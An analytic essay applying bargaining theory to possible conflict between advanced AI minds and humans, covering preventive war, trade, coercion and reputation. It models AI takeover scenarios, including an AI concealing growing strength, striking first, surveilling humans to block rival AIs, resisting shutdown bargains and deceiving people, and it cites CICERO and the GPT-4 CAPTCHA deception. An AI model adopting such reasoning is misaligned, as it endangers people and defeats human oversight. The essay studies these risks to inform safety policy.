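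Fearon argued that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so a disagreement between them must come from private information that one of them has a reason to hide. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's intelligence service had given its army a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Russian leaders thought Japan was much weaker and refused to make concessions. Japan could not persuade them by announcing that its forces were good, because they would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An advanced mind that had discovered a flaw in human defences would face the same difficulty, since the humans would repair the flaw as soon as they heard about it.

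A mediator cannot always prevent war. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if the sides are unsure only about each other's willingness to bear the costs of war, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both will accept it. But if strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong party has to receive more than a weak one, so weak parties will pretend to be strong unless doing so carries some risk of war.

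Fearon noted that a rising state may seek out a war to show that it is more powerful than others realize. An advanced mind could launch a limited attack for the same reason, after which the humans might concede everything it wanted.

None of this gives a probability of war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein gives reasons to expect misjudgments that could make a deal fail, but his conclusion that war has a "significant chance" is a judgment about how often that would happen.

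### Shifting power

Even two sides that know each other's strength exactly may fight if that strength is about to change. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining on humans, because companies will train them with more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors.

Suppose a prize worth 1 becomes available each period. A war now would decide who gets it from then on, and would destroy 20 percent of it every period. Humans have an even chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.4 to them per period. If they keep the peace, their chance falls to 1 percent before the next period, and the AI will then concede only about 0.01 per period. To avoid war now, the AI offers them all of this period's prize.

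| Later periods at stake | Humans' total if they fight now | Humans' total if they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.03 |

Once two or more later periods are at stake, the humans do better by fighting, even though the AI has offered them everything it can hand over today. Both sides would prefer a deal that guaranteed the humans a larger share later, but they face a commitment problem because nobody could make the AI honour the deal once it had become strong. Governments have broken treaties in similar circumstances.

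Fearon worked out the condition for a rivalry with no last period. If p₁ is the rising side's chance of winning today, p₂ its chance later, c the cost of war to the declining side and δ the discount factor, the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With p₁ at 0.5, p₂ at 0.99, δ at 0.95 and c at 0.2, the left side is 0.44 and the right side is 0.0005, so the humans attack. Fearon stressed that the declining side need not expect an attack later. In this example the AI never attacks, and the humans fight to avoid the peace terms they would have to accept once the AI had grown stronger.

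The AI would much rather wait, since peace gives it nothing today but about 0.99 in each of the two later periods, or 1.98 in total. But it can work out that the humans will want to fight. Suppose whichever side strikes first has a 60 percent chance of winning. The AI can then expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.44 from striking first, and 0.96 from waiting and being struck. It therefore does better to strike if it puts the chance of a human attack above about 53 percent. So even an AI that wants no war and has every reason to be patient can acquire a motive to attack. It could also try to hide its growing strength until the humans could no longer win.

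Baliga and Sjöström call a war preventive when a declining side starts it to stop a long-term shift in power. A war is preemptive when one side starts it to forestall an attack that seems imminent, as when the AI strikes because it expects the humans to. Fearon compares the second situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting repeatedly does not deter them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts, however, that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He finds it more plausible that this advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems worse.

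Abundance could weaken the humans' motive for preventive war. The table assumes that they value the whole prize a hundred times as much as 1 percent of it, but in a post-scarcity society, 1 percent might provide almost everything people want. If it gave them 90 percent of the benefit of having the whole prize, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 over three periods, whereas even a war that destroyed nothing would be worth only 1.5. This supports the view that abundance favours peace, but the effect comes from satisfying the weaker side and depends on the stronger side continuing to concede that 1 percent.

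Some bargains themselves shift power between the parties. In Goldstein's example, an AI that agreed to let humans switch it off would become weaker, and could not be sure of keeping whatever it had received in return. A bargain that allowed an AI to improve itself would weaken the humans in the same way. Finland faced this difficulty in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, Fearon writes, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war both sides had wanted to avoid.

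Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities. Small, steady changes are less dangerous than sudden ones because the two sides can adjust the terms of their bargain as they go. Fearon adds that a rising power may gain by giving up some sources of its new strength if this keeps its rival from attacking. An advanced mind might therefore have a selfish reason to accept early limits on its growth, provided humans could check that it was complying.

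### When victory is permanent

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that a long future can favour war, contrary to the common view that it favours peace because each side has more to lose by ruining the relationship. If doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the gains from war compound, and a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

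An invented example shows how this works between equals. Two sides evenly split a prize worth 1 each year, and each has to spend 0.1 a year on arms to deter the other, so peace is worth 0.4 a year to each. A war would consume one year's prize. The winner would then get the whole prize every year and need no arms, so an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 a year. By fighting, each side loses 0.4 in the first year and gains an expected 0.1 in every later year. The gains offset the loss after four more years, and war is better over any longer period. If the years continue indefinitely, war is better for any side whose discount factor is above 0.8.

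The example depends on the cost of staying armed. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) likewise begins with adversaries who cannot enforce long-term contracts about arms. McBride and Skaperdas later reported in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014) that conflict in a laboratory became more likely as the future mattered more.

Advanced minds that do not age might care a great deal about the distant future, which would make a permanent victory unusually attractive to them. The attraction is strongest between minds of similar strength, since each could hope to win the other's half of the resources. A mind that already controls 99 percent of all resources has little left to win from humans, but it might still want a victory that frees it from having to guard against them.

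### Limits on fighting

A war need not become a war of extermination. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, and with these payoffs it should fight a limited war if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

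The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies find such limits using focal points, such as a shoreline, a national border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Each side stops there because it expects the other to do the same. Goldstein thinks these focal points would be missing in a war with AI systems, which may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. Their data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests creating focal points deliberately, for instance by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list pairing each human city with a computer cluster.

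This seems the weakest of Goldstein's explanations for why peace would fail. Fearon remarked that communication should easily solve a similar game, and humans and AI systems could talk. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement on limits if it expects the other to keep it. Some advanced minds would also share human landmarks, since enhanced people have bodies and homes, and uploads remember having them. The more serious difficulty is that this game might not apply to a much stronger mind, which would not need the other side's restraint if it could win a total war with almost no losses.

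### Why the weak may fight harder

The odds of winning, which the models so far treat as given, also depend on how hard each side tries. In *The Paradox of Power*, Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to devote a larger share of their resources to fighting. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in fighting effort brings a large advantage in the outcome.

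Heley (2022), in a tutorial also titled *The Paradox of Power*, sets out a model of this sort. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything that both sides produce goes into a common pool, and side 1 receives the share

F₁ᵐ ÷ (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

where F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts and m is the decisiveness of conflict.

Suppose advanced minds have 99 units of resources and humans have 1, and each unit spent on production yields one unit of goods. The humans do best to spend their whole unit on fighting, since spending it on production would add almost nothing to the pool of goods. The advanced minds then choose how much to spend on fighting so that they end up with the most goods.

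| Decisiveness (m) | Units the advanced minds spend on fighting | Humans' share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.6% |

When m is 1, humans with 1 percent of the resources end up with 10 percent of the goods. The advanced minds could reduce this share by fighting harder, but the extra effort would take more from production than it would win back. When m is 5, the humans end up with less than 1 percent of the goods.

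The example favors humans because it assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides. If each unit of the advanced minds' effort were a thousand times as effective, the humans' share would fall from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent, even with m at 1. So the paradox helps people who are poor but can still fight effectively, and does little for people who are outmatched in skill as well as in numbers and equipment.

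### Fear of a rival built by humans

An advanced mind that wants nothing humans own may still fear that humans will build a rival to it, as Soares argued. This reverses the roles in the power-shift model, making the mind the side whose power might decline.

Such a mind would risk losing a large part of what it has. Suppose it receives 99 percent of a yearly prize worth 1, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that humans build an equal rival, which would reduce its share to 50 percent from then on. With a discount factor of 0.95, this danger lowers the expected present value of its share by about 1.6 years' worth of the prize. In the attack condition, this amount is F, the value of removing the threat, and it may be far larger than the gain from taking human property.

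But the mind could remove most of the threat without killing anyone. Building a rival takes specialized computers and electricity, and the mind could seize these or watch the people who had them. If doing this used a thousandth of the prize every year, the total, discounted at the same rate, would be 0.02 of a year's prize, or about a week's worth. Killing humans would be the smaller loss only if the fighting, the lost trade and the lost standing together came to less than that.

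This comparison depends on how the mind weighs the future against the present. With a discount factor of 0.999, guarding humans forever would be equivalent to giving up a full year's prize, so a very patient mind has more reason to want a permanent solution. Rapid growth weakens that reason. If the mind could double its resources every year by investing them, it would need to set aside only 0.002 of a year's prize today to guard humans forever. Guarding also becomes harder if people learn to build a powerful mind with ordinary computers, because the mind would then have to watch everyone.

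Killing people might not end the danger, because any survivors would have strong reason to build a rival in secret. People who expect to be killed also have nothing to lose by resisting, but they may agree to give up certain machines if that is all they would lose. Disarmament therefore looks less risky than killing for a mind that can enforce it and is not racing a competitor.

Getting humans to give up the ability to build a rival would be difficult, because that ability may be the main source of their bargaining power. If they gave it up, they would have to accept whatever terms the mind offered afterwards. They might refuse for that reason, as the Finns did in 1939, or hurry to finish a rival before the mind could stop them. A mind that expected them to hurry would have a reason to strike early.

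Goldstein also proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose valuable trade by going to war. He developed this idea with the legal scholar Peter Salib. Trade would also affect an advanced mind's choice between disarming humans and killing them, because guarding humans uses resources continually and gives the mind nothing in return unless they produce something it wants.

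## Models of trade and forced labour

People trade even when one of them does every job better than the other. Economists explain this by comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than the other party would by doing it. Some writers hope this would give advanced minds a reason to keep humans as trading partners. If they are right, the value of the trade an attacker gives up (T in the attack condition) could be large even when humans are weak.

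### Hamburgers and cat videos

In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a human and an AI can each make hamburgers and cat videos, but the AI needs far less energy for both.

| | Joules per hamburger | Joules per cat video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| AI | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The human has the comparative advantage in making videos. If they trade one video for two hamburgers, the human uses 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get a video instead of 20. Any rate between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off than working alone.

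But the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the human puts into one. Suppose the human makes 100 videos a day. Trade then saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, while seizing the human's energy supply would bring it a million. If losing trade were the AI's only reason not to attack, it would attack at any chance of success above one in a thousand. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* puts this threshold at one in fifty thousand, but at those odds the AI could expect to gain only 20 joules a day, less than the 1,000 it saves by trading.

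Fear of losing its own property would restrain the AI far more than the prospect of losing trade. If it ran on a billion joules a day and would lose all of that in a failed attack, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance of success before it attacked, and almost none of this caution would come from trade.

### Trade as a way out of conflict

Trade has a much larger role in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, Virginia Law Review), which proposes giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. Its first game models what Salib and Goldstein expect without these rights. Under present law, an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. In the game, humans "attack" by deleting the AI, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by stopping humans from pursuing their goals. Each side wants its attack to be permanent,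 because a surviving opponent could hit back.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 and ignoring yields nothing. If the other side does not attack, attacking yields 5,000 and ignoring yields 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking regardless of what the other does, yet both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

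The result depends on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack yielded less than 3,000, mutual peace would also be an equilibrium, as in the example of Hobbes's anticipation. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down. A peace treaty would not help either, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts, however, are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and make another deal the next day. In the model, a deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

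| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual trade, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, it should trade as long as that chance is below five in six. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI produces, because giving up that power would be a convincing sign of peaceful intent.

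They leave discounting out of the model, on the grounds that it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. With a constant discount factor δ, though, an endless series of deals is worth only

3 ÷ (1 − δ)

If the parties trade once a year and the yearly discount factor is 0.95, all future trade is worth 60, far less than 5,000. If they trade once a day, it is worth about 21,000. The argument therefore holds only if trade is frequent, or large compared with what an attacker could seize.

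The model also fixes the spoils of an attack at 5,000, while income from trade continues forever. But an attacker could invest what it seized. At a return of 0.1% per round, 5,000 would bring in 5 a round, more than the 3 from trade, so the trader would never catch up. Garfinkel and Skaperdas used the same compounding to show that a long future can favour war.

Salib and Goldstein support their view with research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is evidence that trade can calm hostile groups of humans, but none of these groups could do all of the other's work at a five-hundredth of the cost.

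### How strong a mind would have to be

Salib and Goldstein concede that neither the losses from fighting nor the benefits of trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. It could attack with trivial losses and risk, and it would have no need to trade if it did everything better than humans and faced no limit on its own labour. They write that we are "dead either way" if the first AI systems that humans consider for rights are already too strong to restrain.

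They expect few systems to be that strong, because humans can keep a comparative advantage however large the gap in ability. An AI that can copy itself has plenty of time, but each copy needs chips and electricity. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. While its chips are steering repair robots around a server hall, they can't search for primes. If chips are its scarcest resource, it does better to hire people for the repairs and pay them in things that take few chips to provide, such as energy.

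The argument fails if the AI lacks energy more than anything else, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let humans starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might escape the shortage by building fusion reactors. That would help for a while, but minds that kept copying themselves until they used the Sun's whole output would be short of energy again. So this protection may last only until growth uses up the surplus energy.

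Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) makes a similar case for the nearer future. It argues that scarce computing power will force AI systems to specialize, leaving people the work that depends on judgment, physical presence and improvisation.

### Whether the wage would buy food

Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but it does not guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on. For this reason, *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues against relying on comparative advantage to secure human flourishing.

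The hamburger example obscures this problem by assuming that a hamburger can be produced with 5 joules, which is impossible because a real one contains about a million joules of food energy. The AI can make a video itself with 20 joules, so it would never trade more than 20 joules for one. The human spends 10,000 joules on the video and so recovers at most 0.2 percent of the energy used. A person could survive on these terms only with another source of income.

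*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives several reasons why humans would fare better than horses did after the engine arrived. Engines could replace horses completely, but AI systems are not perfect substitutes for people. People can also use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AI systems and will spend the profits on one another's services. A reader objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat. Owning the AI systems would solve that problem, but only while advanced minds respected people's ownership.

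Salib and Goldstein argue that if working chips are immensely valuable to an AI, it will pay the people who maintain them handsomely, perhaps with scientific breakthroughs. They add that machine-made goods may take a shrinking share of all spending as they become cheaper, as farming and manufacturing did when they became more efficient, leaving a growing share for work that only humans can do. They present this prosperity as possible but not guaranteed. Wages would still be limited, because nobody pays a repairer more than the repair would cost by other means, however valuable the chips are.

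### Replacing the trading partner

An advanced mind may be able to use a robot instead of a human worker. Suppose a person's food, housing and land use 5 units of energy a day, and the person's work saves the mind 6. The mind gains 1 unit by employing the person. If a robot could do the same work on 2 units, the mind would gain 4 by using the robot, and it might want the person's 5 units to run two more robots. Textbook examples of trade between countries, such as England and Portugal, leave this out because one country cannot build a more productive replacement for the other.

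Human help could even have negative value. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared it to a toddler's offer to cook dinner. An adult who accepts has to supervise the work, wait for it and throw away the spoiled ingredients, so it would be better to refuse.

Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems would profit from teaching people new skills, and might develop implants that let people do more valuable work. They also suggest that the law could stop AI systems from improving at tasks where humans still have an advantage. But human jobs would then depend on that law and on humans' ability to enforce it.

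Replacing human workers takes time, and trade should protect humans best before the replacement is complete. An AI that killed the staff of its power stations before it had robots to run them would soon lose its electricity. Until the robots were ready, T would be very large, even if the AI thought human work was clumsy. Each new robot would reduce T, and people who foresaw this would face the problem of shifting power, since the AI could not easily promise to keep needing them.

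### Taking instead of buying

The argument from trade assumes that the stronger side has to buy what it wants. Yudkowsky remarked that comparative advantage did not keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrived. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees, but for a different reason. It argues that the theory never applied to horses, because they could not refuse to work and so were not trading with their owners.

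Comparative advantage is also compatible with slavery in the example David Ricardo used to explain the theory. England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If each specializes, the two countries can produce more in total. Neither will accept terms that leave it worse off than it would be alone, so trade cannot harm either of them. Suppose a dictator of England then conquers Portugal. He would still assign cloth and wine according to comparative advantage, because that yields the most, but the Portuguese could no longer choose to be left alone, and how they lived would depend on him.

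Salib and Goldstein answer that force destroys much of what the attacker wants. War kills workers, and a side that expects to lose can burn its own crops. They suggest that humans could prepare a system to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were about to lose, which might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. Their argument gives a stronger reason not to attack humans than not to enslave them, because an enslaver keeps the workers alive and the factories running.

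Another of their games shows how exploitation can be stable. In it, humans exploit AI systems that have a few basic rights, but one can reverse the roles. If advanced minds exploit humans and the humans obey, the minds get 3,500 and the humans 1,500. If the humans revolt, each side gets 1,000, so the humans obey. If the minds left the humans alone, each side would get 3,000, so the minds exploit them. Exploitation is stable in this game only if it yields more than 4,000 in total, because the humans must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying and the minds must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting.

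### When employers use force

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar asked what makes it profitable to force people to work. He started from Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The state was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, but peasants were leaving for better soil that its conquests had opened up along the Volga. An estate without peasants produced no income, so landowners competed for the workers who remained. Domar reasoned that this would drive wages up to nearly everything a worker produced. The government ended the competition by gradually taking away the peasants' right to move.

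Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two can. If land is free and people may leave, nobody will work for a landowner who pays less than they could earn on their own farm.

He also reasoned that an owner would do better to free his slaves when a free worker's output exceeds a slave's by more than the difference between the free worker's wage and the slave's keep. Invented figures show how this depends on the supply of land.

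| | Plentiful land | Crowded land |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a free worker | 10 | 5 |
| Output of a slave | 7 | 4 |
| Free worker's wage | 9 | 3.5 |
| Slave's keep | 3 | 3 |
| Profit from a free worker | 1 | 1.5 |
| Profit from a slave | 4 | 1 |

Slavery is more profitable where land is plentiful, because workers are valuable and free ones can demand high wages. In a crowded country, slaves become free "provided they stay poor," Domar wrote, because owning workers is pointless when free ones earn little more than their food.

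The Black Death is a difficult case for this hypothesis, because it made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarizes a rival view, held by Michael Postan and by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, that scarcity weakened serfdom because peasants could leave for empty farms and town workshops. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use here, and guessed that the landowners had been divided. Those who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted other people's peasants to be free to move. In Russia, the great magnates had favoured free movement because they could outbid the soldiers for peasants. The peasants lost these allies when Ivan the Terrible and a civil war broke the magnates' power.

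*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, combines two opposing effects of labour scarcity in one model. Employers can spend resources on coercion, which makes refusing to work less attractive. Scarcity increases coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, which makes forced work more valuable, but it also reduces coercion by giving workers better alternatives elsewhere. The overall result depends on which effect is larger.

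A post-scarcity society would resemble a country with free land, in that people could live comfortably without a job. They would ask a high price for any service that advanced minds still wanted from them, which would give the minds more reason to use force. Abundance would help people resist only if they had somewhere to go that the minds could not reach. Several minds competing for human workers might protect them, as the magnates did, unless the minds agreed to stop competing.

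### Worthless labour

If human labour becomes almost worthless, the motive for slavery that Domar described disappears, but so does the protection that trade gives people. Suppose a person produces 0.01 units a day and needs 3 to live. An enslaver would lose 2.99 units a day even without paying for guards. But a mind that removed this person would lose at most 0.01 units a day in trade, and could use the 3 units the person would have consumed for something else.

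Valuable labour creates the opposite risk. In the example with plentiful land, a slave yields the owner 4 before the cost of guards. If guards cost 1, the owner keeps 3, compared with only 1 from a free worker paid 9. If the free worker accepted 6, the owner would keep 4 and would do better by hiring. Owners therefore have more reason to enslave people who can demand almost everything they produce than people who accept less.

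Trade alone would protect humans from both removal and enslavement only if they could do work that is valuable when done willingly and worth much less when forced. Careful judgment might qualify, because an overseer cannot easily tell whether someone is doing it badly on purpose. But an advanced mind may be a better overseer than any human, and the more closely it can check the work, the less it loses by using force.

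### Extraction without force

An advanced mind could also take most of the gains from voluntary trade with humans, without threatening anyone. In the hamburger example, both sides gain at any price between one and four hamburgers per video. A single AI buying from billions of humans could offer barely more than one hamburger and keep nearly all of the gain. The humans would accept because refusing would leave them slightly worse off. Several AI systems competing for videos would push the price towards four.

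Deceit can make people accept a deal that leaves them worse off. If each deal costs a person 1 percent of their remaining wealth, they have about 37 percent left after 100 deals and less than 1 percent after 500. People stop buying from someone they know is cheating them, so deceit works best where buyers cannot judge what they received, as with medical or financial advice, or where the product creates a craving. An advanced mind that deceives people does not have to fight them, and it keeps its trade and standing as long as nobody finds out. Deceit can therefore be worthwhile for a much smaller gain than an attack would require.

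Salib and Goldstein mention early examples of deception by AI. Meta's CICERO, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy, persuaded human players to form alliances and then broke them. In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would help it pass a CAPTCHA. These cases show that AI systems can deceive people for an immediate advantage, but not that they could exploit people through deception for years.

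Most American states let children cancel their contracts, to protect them from foolish bargains. Salib and Goldstein use this rule to argue that AI systems should not get contract rights until they can use those rights to their own benefit. An adult human dealing with a far more capable mind would be in the child's position. A right to cancel would give people some protection, but it would also make advanced minds less willing to deal with them, because people could back out of any bargain.

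Freely accepting one contract can also leave people unable to refuse the next. The Russian soldiers who received land lent money to peasants who were still free to leave. According to the historian Vasily Klyuchevsky, whose account Domar used, the peasants could not repay these debts, which became the main thing that kept them from moving. Other historians put more weight on legislation. Technology could create similar dependence without a loan. A person whose heart relied on an implant that only one supplier could update would have to accept whatever that supplier demanded.

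### What else humans might have

Humans might keep legal powers after their labour lost its value. If institutions still counted human votes and signatures, a mind that wanted those institutions' support would have a reason to keep people alive and manipulate them.

Advanced minds might also want knowledge that only humans have, such as memories, languages and the details of how human brains work. This would protect people much less, because a mind would no longer need them once it had copied the information. It would need them for longer if it wanted to study how they change over time.

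Some minds might value a thing because a human made it. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI systems trained on human writing could come to prefer that humans perform certain tasks. Robots could not satisfy this preference, so they would not replace the humans who did this work. But the supply of such work would be limited and its price high, and Domar expected employers to use force under these conditions. A mind that wanted admiration would gain little from forcing people to praise it, but one that enjoyed command might prefer people who had no choice.

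Humans would also be useful as hostages if some advanced minds cared about them. A hostile mind could threaten people to win concessions from a kinder one, and the more the kinder mind cared, the more it might give up. People would then be in danger even if the hostile mind had no use for their labour or property.

Robbing the weak can also disrupt trade among the strong. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders could not recover their money once a merchant was in prison, and they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

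## Models of reputation among advanced minds

Other advanced minds might react to an attack on humans much as foreign lenders did to the Inquisition's seizures. If they stopped dealing with a mind that had robbed or killed humans, that mind would lose standing (R in the attack condition). This loss could deter an attack even if humans had nothing to sell and no way to fight back.

### Cooperation between equals

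Repetition can make peace worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally strong minds meet every year, neither can destroy the other, and their payoffs are those in Salib and Goldstein, in thousands. Each gets 3 a year if both keep the peace and 1 if each preys on the other. If only one preys, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose each mind keeps the peace until the other preys on it, and then preys every year. With a discount factor of δ, lasting peace is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − δ). A mind that breaks the peace gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Peace is therefore worth at least as much as predation if

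3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. More generally, let x be the payoff from preying on a peaceful partner, y the payoff from mutual peace and z the payoff from mutual predation. Peace can last if

x − y ≤ (y − z) × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side is the one-off gain from breaking the peace, and the right side is the discounted value of everything lost afterwards. A milder punishment requires more patience. If the victim retaliated for only two years, δ would have to be at least 0.62.

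The discount factor also has to include the chance that the two will meet again. If a mind weights next year's payoff at 0.95 but has only a 50% chance of another meeting, its effective discount factor is 0.475, and it does better by preying. Even very patient minds may fail to cooperate, because mutual predation every year is also an equilibrium.

### When the victim cannot retaliate

This mechanism works only if the victim can reduce the predator's later payoffs. Humans who are too weak to retaliate can only stop trading. If a mind could earn more each year from their seized property than from trading with them, losing that trade would not deter it, no matter how patient it is.

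Any restraint then has to come from the attacker's peers. Suppose dealing with them is worth v a year, and q is the chance that they see the attack and ostracize the attacker for good, starting next year. A one-off gain of g is not worth the risk if

g < q × v × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

If v is 10 and δ is 0.95, all future dealings are worth 190. A 10 percent chance of ostracism then deters any attack that would gain less than 19.

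Abundance makes this deterrent much stronger. Suppose a mind collects a tenth of the Sun's output and earns 1 percent of its income by dealing with peers. Seizing all the sunlight that reaches Earth would add only about 4.5 parts in a billion to its yearly income. With the same discount factor, the seizure would be an expected loss if there were even about a one in two million chance that peers would ostracize the mind for it. Fear that humans would build a rival could still justify a larger risk.

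All of this assumes that peers would ostracize the attacker even though they would lose a trading partner. The outcast could also tempt some of them back by offering better terms. Peers could respond by shunning anyone who trades with an outcast, but they would need a reason to start doing so.

Advanced minds might punish attacks on humans to improve their own reputations. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews evidence that human bystanders punish selfishness partly to show that they are trustworthy, and punish less when they have a more direct way to show it. But this motive depends on other advanced minds already admiring those who punish attacks on humans. Self-protection is a more basic motive, because an attack on humans might be a sign that the attacker will also prey on its peers.

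### What an attack tells other minds

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 advanced minds, 100 would prey on their peers if they got the chance, and the other 900 are trustworthy toward their peers. Nobody can tell which are which, so everyone starts by assuming that any given mind has a 10 percent chance of being predatory. If 90 percent of the predatory minds and 10 percent of the trustworthy ones attack humans, there are 90 attackers of each kind. Seeing a mind attack humans therefore raises the estimated chance that it is predatory from 10 to 50 percent.

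The result depends heavily on how many trustworthy minds attack humans.

| Share of trustworthy minds that attack humans | Suspicion after an attack | Suspicion after restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, both kinds of mind attack humans equally often, so peers cannot infer from an attack how the attacker would treat them.

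Whether peers ostracize the attacker also depends on what they could gain or lose by dealing with it. Suppose a peer gains 3 from a deal with a trustworthy mind and loses 5 from a deal with a predatory one. The peer should refuse once it puts the probability that the other mind is predatory above 37.5 percent. An attack on humans raises that probability enough only if fewer than about one in six trustworthy minds attack them.

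The share of trustworthy minds that attack humans depends on how their peers react. If peers ostracize attackers, trustworthy minds have a reason to leave humans alone. The few attackers are then mostly minds that care little about future dealings, which are also the minds most likely to prey on their peers. If peers ignore attacks, trustworthy minds may join in, and attacks no longer help peers tell who is trustworthy. Either pattern can sustain itself, but humans are safe only in the first. Their safety therefore depends on what peers take an attack to mean, even if the minds have the same strength, wealth and patience in both patterns.

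If the threat of ostracism deterred every attack, minds would have no examples to learn from, and each would have to guess how the others would interpret an attack. A shared property law might resolve this uncertainty by serving as a focal point.

### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs' concern for their reputation with each other would not protect humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website, they ask whether one AI would refuse to work with another that had stolen from humans. They think it most likely would not refuse, since nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. On their view, an AI could consistently betray humans and still respect the property of other AIs. They add that all the AIs would probably prefer this arrangement to pretending that slow and stupid primates own almost everything on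 Earth.

The farmer's neighbours learn nothing about him from his collecting eggs, because both honest and dishonest farmers do that, as in the last row of the table. They might learn something if he tortured the hen for amusement, since few honest farmers do that. So an advanced mind's peers would learn more from its attack on humans if the attack brought it little benefit. If human property is worth almost nothing to the attacker, its peers may wonder why it attacked.

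A farmer has no contract with a hen, but humans might have years of dealings with advanced minds. A mind that broke its promises to humans would show its peers how it treats promises once the other side is weak. Its peers would have to work out whether it preys only on baseline humans, in which case other minds have nothing to fear, or on anyone weak enough, in which case every mind less powerful than the attacker might be at risk.

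The hen analogy is more convincing if a wide gap separates advanced minds from humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It is less convincing in a society with many degrees of enhancement, where a slightly enhanced person has more in common with the victim than with the most powerful attacker.

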